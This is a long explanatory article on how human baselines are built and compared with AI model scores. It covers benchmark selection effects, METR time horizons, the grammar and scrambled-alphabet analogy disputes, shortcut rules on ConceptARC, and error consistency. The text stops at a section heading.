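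A group that solves 90.8 per cent of the seeds on one attempt cannot have a family pass^4 above 90.8 per cent, however its errors cluster, because getting all 16 attempts right requires getting the seed right. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4 per cent is slightly above that ceiling, but the difference is smaller than its margin of error of 4.3 points. The other 17 models are below the ceiling, and the study does not establish how many of them are more reliable than people.

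Some of the models' failures are also hard to interpret without human answers to the variants. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, while there were few mistakes on the other three questions. Kelly and colleagues checked that this variant was clear and followed the same logic as the others. They can't say whether people would also find it harder, because no raters tried it.

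Giving people all 16 attempts would be tedious, and their memory of earlier attempts would spoil the comparison. A more practical experiment would give each person the four questions in a family once each, some weeks apart. Researchers could compare the share of people who got all four right with the equivalent score for models, which Kelly and colleagues call *family pass^1*. If people were 90.8 per cent accurate on each question and their errors were independent, 68 per cent of them would get all four right.

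### Two selection effects

Kelly and colleagues selected for questions that models had failed and for questions that people had solved. Both criteria make people look better relative to models than they would on a random sample of easy questions.

The first rule excludes every question that the original five models always got right. As Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, a model's score therefore does not measure its accuracy on everyday questions. But the rule keeps some questions that models rarely get wrong. If each of the five models had a 98 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen to target those models' particular mistakes.

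The second rule inflates the human score because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and to calculate the baseline. Suppose all the seeds were equally hard and each person had an 80 per cent chance of solving any of them. By luck, 82 per cent of the seeds would get at least three correct answers from the four people. Recorded accuracy on those seeds would be 87.5 per cent, but four new people would still score about 80 per cent on them. Some seeds were in fact harder than others, so part of the rise to 90.8 per cent is genuine, but a new group would probably score somewhat below that figure. The rule also guarantees a recorded score of at least 75 per cent, because every seed it keeps has at least three correct answers out of four.

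Despite these advantages for people, 12 of the 18 models had a pass@1 above 90.8 per cent, two of them by less than a point. This is fairly good evidence that the best models answer these questions more accurately than the raters did, at least on a single attempt. The models' scores include the variants, but the leading models did about as well on variants as on seeds.

Kelly and colleagues use the human answers to check that the questions are easy, not to rank people against models, so the selection matters less. When they counted only the 86 families whose seed all four people solved, the models were just as unreliable. Thirteen of the 18 models had a lower family pass^4 on these families than on the other 50.

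A reviewer also examined the 248 wrong answers and blamed the rater for 244 of them. One question asked about an event that had never happened, and three of the four raters named a real treaty. On another, three of the four missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. The reviewer may have blamed raters too often in some of the discarded families, since the later audit found many faulty questions.

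### Different questions are hard for people and models

People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 per cent) and on reasoning and language (77 per cent). They were most accurate on questions about images (84 per cent). The models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (98 per cent) and least accurate on images (83 per cent).

The same reversal appeared in narrower categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people, but models did poorly at them. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

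Kelly and colleagues caution that the human scores cover all 315 original seeds, while the model scores cover only the 136 that remained. They therefore compare the order of the categories, not the scores. The difference in questions is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the five models used to select the seeds showed the same order of broad categories across all 315. However, all the seeds were written to make models fail, so the order might differ on ordinary questions.

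Extra reasoning helped models mainly where they were already stronger than people. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on image tasks. A single average hides these differences, so a separate human baseline for each kind of task is more useful. Even if people and models have similar averages within a category, they may still fail on different questions.

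### Whom to test

Kelly and colleagues describe the rules their raters followed but not the raters' ages, education or pay.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general standard for judging progress towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly, high school), and give people and AI systems the same instructions, examples and tools. They would then report what percentage of the people each system outperformed on each of ten abilities, including memory, attention and reasoning.

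This kind of baseline shows how much people vary. If half of a sample scores 100 per cent and the other half scores 80, the average is 90, but nobody scores 90. A system that scores 92 beats the average score but outperforms only half the sample.

Other tests need narrower groups. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions under imperfect rules, presents 1,200 scenarios in which the choices are to comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision. Its baseline comes from online workers aged 23 or over who had work experience, with seven people judging each scenario. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, the researchers recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A representative sample of adults would be a poor baseline here, because most people have never designed a machine-learning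 experiment.

### The average person or the best

Researchers must also decide how to combine people's answers. *TasteVal* had at least two experts try each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. If two experts each have an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching some standard, the better attempt will reach it 75 per cent of the time. Adding equally skilled experts would raise the baseline further.

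The choice of baseline would change whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8 per cent, beats people on Humanity's First Exam. The average person scored 90.8 per cent on the final seeds. But each seed was solved by at least one of the four people, so taking the best answer to each would give a human score of 100 per cent. A fair comparison with the best of four people's answers would also give the model four attempts.

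Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whether a system reaches the 99th percentile of the human sample. They note that matching the highest human score would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. A single exceptional person can set the maximum, and a larger sample is more likely to include one.

### Effort, time and tools

Researchers should also report how hard people in the baseline group tried. Paying people for correct answers greatly reduced errors on the Linda problem, so comparing a model with an unpaid group can make the model look better. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told people which option to pick, to filter out anyone who was not paying attention. *TasteVal* paid experts to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before they saw the full task.

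Filtering out inattentive people makes sense when measuring competence, but when measuring typical performance it removes some of the errors that matter. Researchers should make the same decision for models. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and answers cut off by a length limit as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 per cent of the time, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent.

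The amount of time people have can matter even more. In Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, 153 people answered questions about images from ten existing tests. The researchers varied how long people saw each image and whether they read the question first. They reduced every question to two options, so guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. These are the results for the participants who took part online:

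| | Image shown for 0.08 seconds | Image shown for as long as people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before and after the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of 20 models did better than people who had only a glimpse of the image and read the question afterwards. On the same questions, only six of those 20 models did better than people who read the question first and took their time.

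Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard baseline because models also have access to the question while processing the image. But people can score higher than they did in this condition. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, they scored 60.6 per cent, while the original researchers had reported a human score of 98.95 per cent. The new participants could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. This may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different answer formats and the new one used only a sample of the questions.

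The number of answer options also affects scores. When the researchers restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. A baseline from a two-option version would therefore be much too high for a model choosing among five.

Tools and assistance should also match between humans and AI systems. The *TasteVal* experts had the same time and computing budget as the AI systems and used the same AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This allowed the comparison to focus on experimental judgement rather than programming speed.

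Published reports often omit these details. Kang and colleagues examined the papers behind 101 tests of visual question answering and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on. Only one paper stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, calls on developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and pay, how they were recruited, the time allowed, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Under the standard, developers who have no baseline should explain why one would be impractical or uninformative.

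### Working time as a baseline

On long tasks, the time a person needs can be more informative than whether they succeed. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, then estimates how difficult a task an AI agent can handle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human participants, or *baseliners*, are skilled professionals in those fields with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can.

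METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta}$$

where $t$ is the human working time for a task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's *50 per cent time horizon*. When $t$ equals $h$, the predicted chance of success is one-half. With $\beta = 1$, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on one-third of four-hour tasks.

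A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

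The estimate depends on how familiar the baseliners are with the work. METR's participants are experts in their fields but see each task for the first time. A programmer who already knows a piece of software can often fix it much faster than an equally skilled newcomer. In a small METR comparison of five real problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that software.

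Suppose newcomers need ten hours for a task and regular staff need one. An agent that succeeds on such tasks half the time has a ten-hour horizon when measured against newcomers and a one-hour horizon when measured against staff. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelance contractor. This is a reasonable comparison for an AI agent that also lacks background knowledge, but it is less useful for judging whether the agent could replace an experienced member of staff. The gap between newcomers and staff should be smaller on most METR tasks than on the five software problems, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained.

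Several other decisions affect the human times:

- **How to average them.** METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to unusually long times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4}$, or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR (2026) estimates that switching to the ordinary average would raise its human times by about 25 per cent.
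- **What to do with failures.** METR averages only successful attempts. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, baseliners could abandon tasks and mostly had to stop after eight hours. If one person finishes in four hours and two others give up after six, the recorded time is four hours, even though most people needed longer or could not do it.
- **What to do without measurements.** Long tasks are expensive to test on people. In its January 2026 task collection, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

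METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the baseliners were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every human time by the same number changes all the horizons by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

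METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but skilled people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing a model's success rate with people's at each length, because a fixed success rate on very long tasks may be higher than people can achieve. METR has given its human success rates little emphasis because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so better pay would make these data more useful.

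Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. A model can therefore move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

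## Unequal test conditions: the disputes over grammar and analogy

People and a model can answer the same questions under different conditions. One side may have had practice, a choice of two buttons or a tool that the other lacked. In two long disputes, one about grammar and one about analogy, some researchers reported that language models failed where people succeeded. Others changed how the models took the test and got scores close to the human ones. The models are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models, but researchers still disagree about what would have made the tests fair.

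### Which sentences are grammatical?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences broke a rule. Each model judged every sentence ten times, while 80 native speakers each judged ten of the sentences ten times.

The models answered yes far too often. If $y$ is a model's share of yes answers and $c$ is its share of correct answers, the model accepted $y + c - 0.5$ of the grammatical sentences and $y - c + 0.5$ of the ungrammatical ones.

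| | Yes answers | Correct answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% |

People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones.

The models also contradicted themselves. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer, compared with about 3.8 for answers chosen by coin toss. People were more consistent than the models on ungrammatical sentences, and unlike the models, they became more consistent and accurate with repetition. The models' tendency to answer yes was a bigger problem than this inconsistency. When the researchers kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose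 from 75 to 85 per cent.

People and models were compared on consistency under unequal conditions. Most people finished within about nine minutes, so they could remember their earlier answers about a sentence. The models ran on default settings, which allow some randomness in their answers.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, had a more basic objection. The question tests whether a model has learned a grammatical rule, but also whether it understands the phrase "grammatically correct". They therefore ignored the models' answers and looked at the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The *surprisal* of a sentence with words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ is

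$$S = -\sum_i \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

so a less probable sentence has a higher surprisal. For each of the 80 sentences, Hu and colleagues wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue. In a pair such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", a model passes if the first has the lower surprisal.

On this test, the GPT-3 models scored perfectly or nearly so on seven of the eight kinds of sentence. The exception was sentences with nested clauses, which people judged correctly only 47 per cent of the time. The difference in surprisal within a pair also predicted how many people would accept a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

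Hu and colleagues then dealt with a smaller mismatch. People had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had answered freely. When the models were given the exact instructions people had received, davinci-003 no longer favoured "yes", but both GPT-3 models still scored near chance. They did better only when they were judged by probabilities instead of answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, did better than people under the matched instructions.

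Some of the participants' errors may have been disagreements with the answer key. For example, 43 per cent accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key lists as ungrammatical.

### The charge of double standards

In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (*Biolinguistics*, 2024), Leivada, Dentella and Günther replied that Hu and colleagues had applied a double standard, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to rank two. For a closer match, Leivada and colleagues looked for a surprisal cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off classified 60 per cent of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58 per cent for davinci-003, about the same as the models had scored when asked directly. For 13 other models, the figures ranged from 55 to 61 per cent.

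They also questioned the success of the newer models, since the test sentences were online by the time Hu and colleagues used them. Some of the scoring was also generous. Hu and colleagues counted one model's answer, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct because it included the letter C, which stood for "correct".

The cut-off test also has a weakness, because surprisal depends on much besides grammar. A model might give each word of a 20-word grammatical sentence a probability of 1 in 10, and each word of a 6-word ungrammatical sentence a probability of 1 in 100. The sentences would then have probabilities of $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-12}$, making the ungrammatical one 100 million times as probable. Leivada and colleagues tried averaging surprisal over the words and got slightly lower accuracy. Averaging removes the effect of length, but the result still depends on how common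 the words are. Comparing sentences in pairs controls for this, but Leivada and colleagues answer that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so a model that needs the partner already differs from people.

The two sides measured different abilities. Pairs test whether a model's predictions follow a rule, while the yes-or-no question tests whether the model can report a violation. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that children use sophisticated language before they can make explicit judgements about it. The commentary adds that pretrained models also seem unable to make such judgements, but that the ability appears after training on even a small set of instructions and responses containing no grammaticality judgements. That training can hardly have taught the models English grammar. It more likely taught them to answer questions using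 what they had already learned, which supports Hu and colleagues. The GPT-3 models' poor answers still showed a real difference from people, but they were weak evidence that the models had not learned the rules.

Later models answer such questions much better, at least in English. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was perfect on two English constructions and 83 per cent accurate on a third, though its accuracy on the third fell to 29 per cent in Norwegian. Instability also varied by model. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared people and models on a comprehension task in 12 languages. Grok-3's answers were steadier than people's in nine languages and about as steady in the other three, while GPT-4o's were less steady than people's in most languages.

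### Practice for one side only

In another grammar comparison, people and models did the same task but had different preparation. The task used nested sentences such as "The dogs that the cat that the girl feeds chases bark," where the last verb must agree with "dogs" despite the two singular nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

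Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a follow-up by Andrew Lampinen. He noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received none. In a 2024 study, he put a few examples in the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. A few examples are too few to teach English grammar, so they probably just showed the models what the task was, as the training had done for people.

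### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The dispute over analogy began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of their analogy tests. In one test, the string a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet.

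The alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so the critics Hodel and West used a scrambled alphabet in their *Response* (2023) and stated the new order in the problem. They found that GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every kind of problem. They used the human scores only to confirm that their problems were reasonable, not as a standard the model had to reach.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with about 260 people and three models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. On the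 hardest problems, people and models both did badly, with people at 26 per cent and GPT-4 at about 20.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models' weakness was counting, not analogy. One of their problems uses a scrambled alphabet in which the 4th to 10th letters are k w b f z t n and the 13th to 19th are q a h v g m u. If q a h v changes to q a h m, then k w b f changes to k w b t, because the last letter moves forward two places in the scrambled alphabet.

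1. Only the last letter of the first string changes, from v to m.
2. In this alphabet v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the letter has moved two places.
3. The last letter of the new string is f, which is 7th. Two places further on is t, so the answer is k w b t.

A wrong answer can have several causes. A solver who answers k w b z found the right kind of rule but moved one place instead of two. One who answers k w b h moved two places, but in the ordinary alphabet. The answer k w b m follows a different rule, "replace the last letter with m", which also fits the example.

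Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it usually used to look up the letters' positions. Its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's, though neither did very well. The published error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems based on neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 based on letters two places apart. People solved 51.5 per cent of the latter. Webb and colleagues also report that GPT-4 failed one type of problem in nine of ten attempts. In those nine, it wrongly assumed a gap of one between letters instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the gap and answered correctly.

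Lewis and Mitchell reject this defence. They argue that nobody has to work out that f is the 7th letter, because understanding what "next" means in the new alphabet is enough. GPT-4 did seem to understand that, since it always correctly named the next letter in a scrambled alphabet and almost always the previous one. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a solver must still keep track of how many steps to take, which is trivial for a person looking at the alphabet but hard for a model that cannot count reliably.

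Counting explains some failures better than others. It fits problems with a gap of two, but it fits less well when the last letter moves only one place, because GPT-4 could already name the letter it needed. The experiment with code also changed two things at once, since Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning, and testing a version that could reason but not run code would have shown how much.

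Counting letters also cannot explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, which came from puzzles where the solver works out the pattern in a grid of digits and fills in a missing cell.

| | Missing cell always at the bottom right | Missing cell anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% |

When the missing cell was moved from its usual place at the end, GPT-4 went from beating people to trailing them badly, although it could identify the cell's position in all nine checks. A model can fill a final cell by continuing the text, so the usual layout may have given GPT-4 an advantage that explains why it did so well on the original version.

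### What newer models do with the scrambled alphabet

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems to five recent models.

| | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
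| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five beat the human score of 51.5 per cent on the harder set. That baseline is loose because it comes from Webb and colleagues' 97 online participants, who received $3 for a session of up to ten minutes. The test also uses a single scrambled alphabet that has been public since 2023, so contamination is possible. Even so, GPT-5.4's scores show that a language model can handle an unfamiliar alphabet almost perfectly. It scored 89 per cent on the easier set with low reasoning effort and 99 per cent with high, so a verdict on the model would still depend partly on its settings.

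### Obstacles that only models face

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. A system can have an ability and fail to show it, or do well on a test without having the ability. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models are usually quick to suspect that a model succeeded without having the ability, but accept a failure as showing that the model lacks it.

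Millière and Rathkopf avoid claims about what a model "knows" by defining competence as the capacity to meet a norm "under fair testing conditions". Conditions are fair when nothing unrelated to the ability gets in the way. They call the mistake of overlooking such obstacles *auxiliary oversight* and describe three kinds.

A model may fail because the task makes an extra demand, such as counting letters in a test of analogy, or because it has too little room to compute. Requiring an immediate answer, rather than letting the model write out its steps, is like asking a person to do a long calculation without pen and paper. The model may also fail because one process inside it interferes with another. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and found that a network could develop a general method and still give wrong answers for a time, because answers it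 had memorised earlier interfered.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't do the task as people do. If a model adds any two numbers correctly by a method no person uses, it can still add. Some linguists, for instance, deny that language models have grammatical competence, however well they score, because the models learn by predicting words.

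Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the argument about obstacles. They warned that if defenders can call any test that works for people unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like abilities. This is a serious problem for anyone who only asserts that a test was unfair. Millière and Rathkopf require more than that. An obstacle must be separate from the ability being tested and must make performance worse, so a defender has to name the obstacle, remove it and show that scores rise. Lampinen did this convincingly, while Webb and colleagues provided less clear evidence because they also let GPT-4 reason at length.

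### Right answers from the wrong rules

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the scrambled-alphabet study with Martha Lewis, has the opposite worry, that models often get the right answer for the wrong reason. She argues this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture.

The evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, both as images and as text with a number for each colour. The human scores came from an earlier study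 in which people saw images.

| | Text | Images | Images, with code tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

The results in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) show that giving people and models the same format does not make a test fair. The paper mentions the argument that, since people see images, only models that also see images can be fairly compared with them. But the models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image, which has little to do with abstract reasoning. In a substantial share of cases, they stated the intended rule and still produced the wrong grid.

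Beger and colleagues had asked the models to state their rules as well as produce a grid. Among puzzles the models solved correctly from text, the stated rule was the intended one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. If the 70 per cent figure held for o3 alone, o3 would have solved about 54 per cent of all the puzzles with the intended rule (0.70 × 77.1) and people about 66 per cent (0.90 × 73.0), which would reverse their order.

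In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. It would probably fail if someone numbered the colours differently, although the numbering shouldn't affect the answer.

A model may not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules more than 90 per cent of the time, including when both were wrong.

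The text format may partly explain the unintended rules. People who see the grids in colour cannot sort the colours by code number. They might also find numerical patterns if they saw the grids as numbers, but the comparison did not test this.

Beger and colleagues do not call a model's rule incorrect when it differs from the one a person would use, although Mitchell's worry about such rules might look like mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Mitchell that a strategy has to work generally. The two positions therefore lead to the same test, which is to change features that should not matter. Claude's rule would be an unusual but real solution if it still worked after the colour codes changed, and a shortcut if it did not.

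Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, came closer to such a test with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve instead of the usual few. The best open model tested got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If every error had been an independent slip, the best model would have solved all ten about 1 per cent of the time ($0.635^{10}$). If it had either fully understood or completely missed the rule in each puzzle, the figure would have been 63.5 per cent. The result lies between the two, which suggests a mixture of slips, wrong rules and rules that work on only some grids.

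### When help does the work

Mitchell also describes Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had learned to tell from people's faces when to stop tapping, so the questioner's presence, which looked like a normal part of the test, was giving him the answers.

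Help makes a test fairer when it removes an obstacle but leaves the solver to do what the test is meant to measure. Lampinen's examples meet this standard because people had already received similar help. But examples can also reveal a trick for solving the problem. GPT-3 improved sharply on one type of Hagendorff and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles after seeing two solved examples. The examples may have helped it understand the task, or it may only have copied a procedure from them.

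Grammar offers a similar contrast. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked to judge a sentence often begin by paraphrasing it, which can remove the error they are supposed to find. Telling a model to judge the sentence exactly as written would remove that obstacle without revealing anything about grammar. The paper proposes a stronger remedy, *grammar prompting*, which puts an explanation of the grammar before the judgement. A model that writes its own explanation is still relying on what it has learned, but an explanation written by a person or a stronger model supplies part of the knowledge being tested.

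The code in the analogy dispute is harder to classify. GPT-4 wrote the code itself and still had to work out the rule, so the code did not solve the analogy for it. But replacing letters with their positions turns q a h v → q a h m into 13 14 15 16 → 13 14 15 18, which replaces the unfamiliar alphabet with ordinary numerical order. Allowing the code is fair when testing whether GPT-4 can reason by analogy at all, but not when testing whether it can do so in an unfamiliar order, which is what Lewis and Mitchell set out to test.

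Researchers could settle such a case by testing both people and models on the scrambled alphabet, with and without a number printed beside each letter. If the numbers brought the models up to the human level and made no difference to people, counting would have been an obstacle only for the models. If the numbers helped both equally, they would have made the problems easier for everyone, and the gap between people and models would remain.

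## Whether people and machines fail on the same items

A person and a model can take the same test under equal conditions, get the same score and still miss different questions. Two students who each get 90 out of 100 may have missed the same ten questions, or they may have no wrong answers in common.

Vision researchers developed the usual way to measure whether people and machines fail on the same items. On ordinary photographs, people and neural networks both named the object correctly about 96 per cent of the time, so accuracy could not show whether they recognised objects in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) instead compared their answers picture by picture.

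### How to measure shared failures

*Error consistency* is how far two reasoners fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two reasoners agree in outcome on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), compares this with the observed agreement:

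$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

If two reasoners are each 90 per cent accurate, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 88 per cent of items, $\kappa$ is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. On 100 items, each makes ten errors, and they share four of them.

| Errors shared, out of 10 each | Agreement in outcome | $\kappa$ |
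|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 (as expected by chance) | 82% | 0 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two reasoners are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the probability that one copies the other's outcome on an item, if it otherwise answers independently. Copying on a third of the items would produce a $\kappa$ of 0.33.

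The measure is harder to interpret when the two accuracies differ. If a person is 75 per cent accurate and a model 95 per cent, they can agree on at most 80 per cent of items, and $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.27 even if the person fails every item the model fails. If one of them is perfect, $\kappa$ is always zero.

### People and neural networks in 2020

In the largest of the 2020 comparisons, ten people and a set of neural networks sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the people saw it for a fifth of a second.

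| Pair | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| Person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| Person and ResNet-50, a later standard network | 0.068 |
| Person and CORnet-S, modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People often failed on the same pictures as one another, but people and networks shared failures hardly more often than expected by chance. Networks also failed on the same pictures as one another, even when their designs differed. The highest agreement score for any pair was 0.793, between two networks with 121 and 18 layers. CORnet-S had led a ranking of brain-like networks, but it made almost the same mistakes as the ordinary ResNet-50.

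Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies. People were more accurate than the networks on the altered pictures, and this difference may explain some of the gap in the table because it lowers $\kappa$ by itself. High consistency would have revealed less about their strategies, because different procedures can produce the same mistakes.

### What larger networks changed

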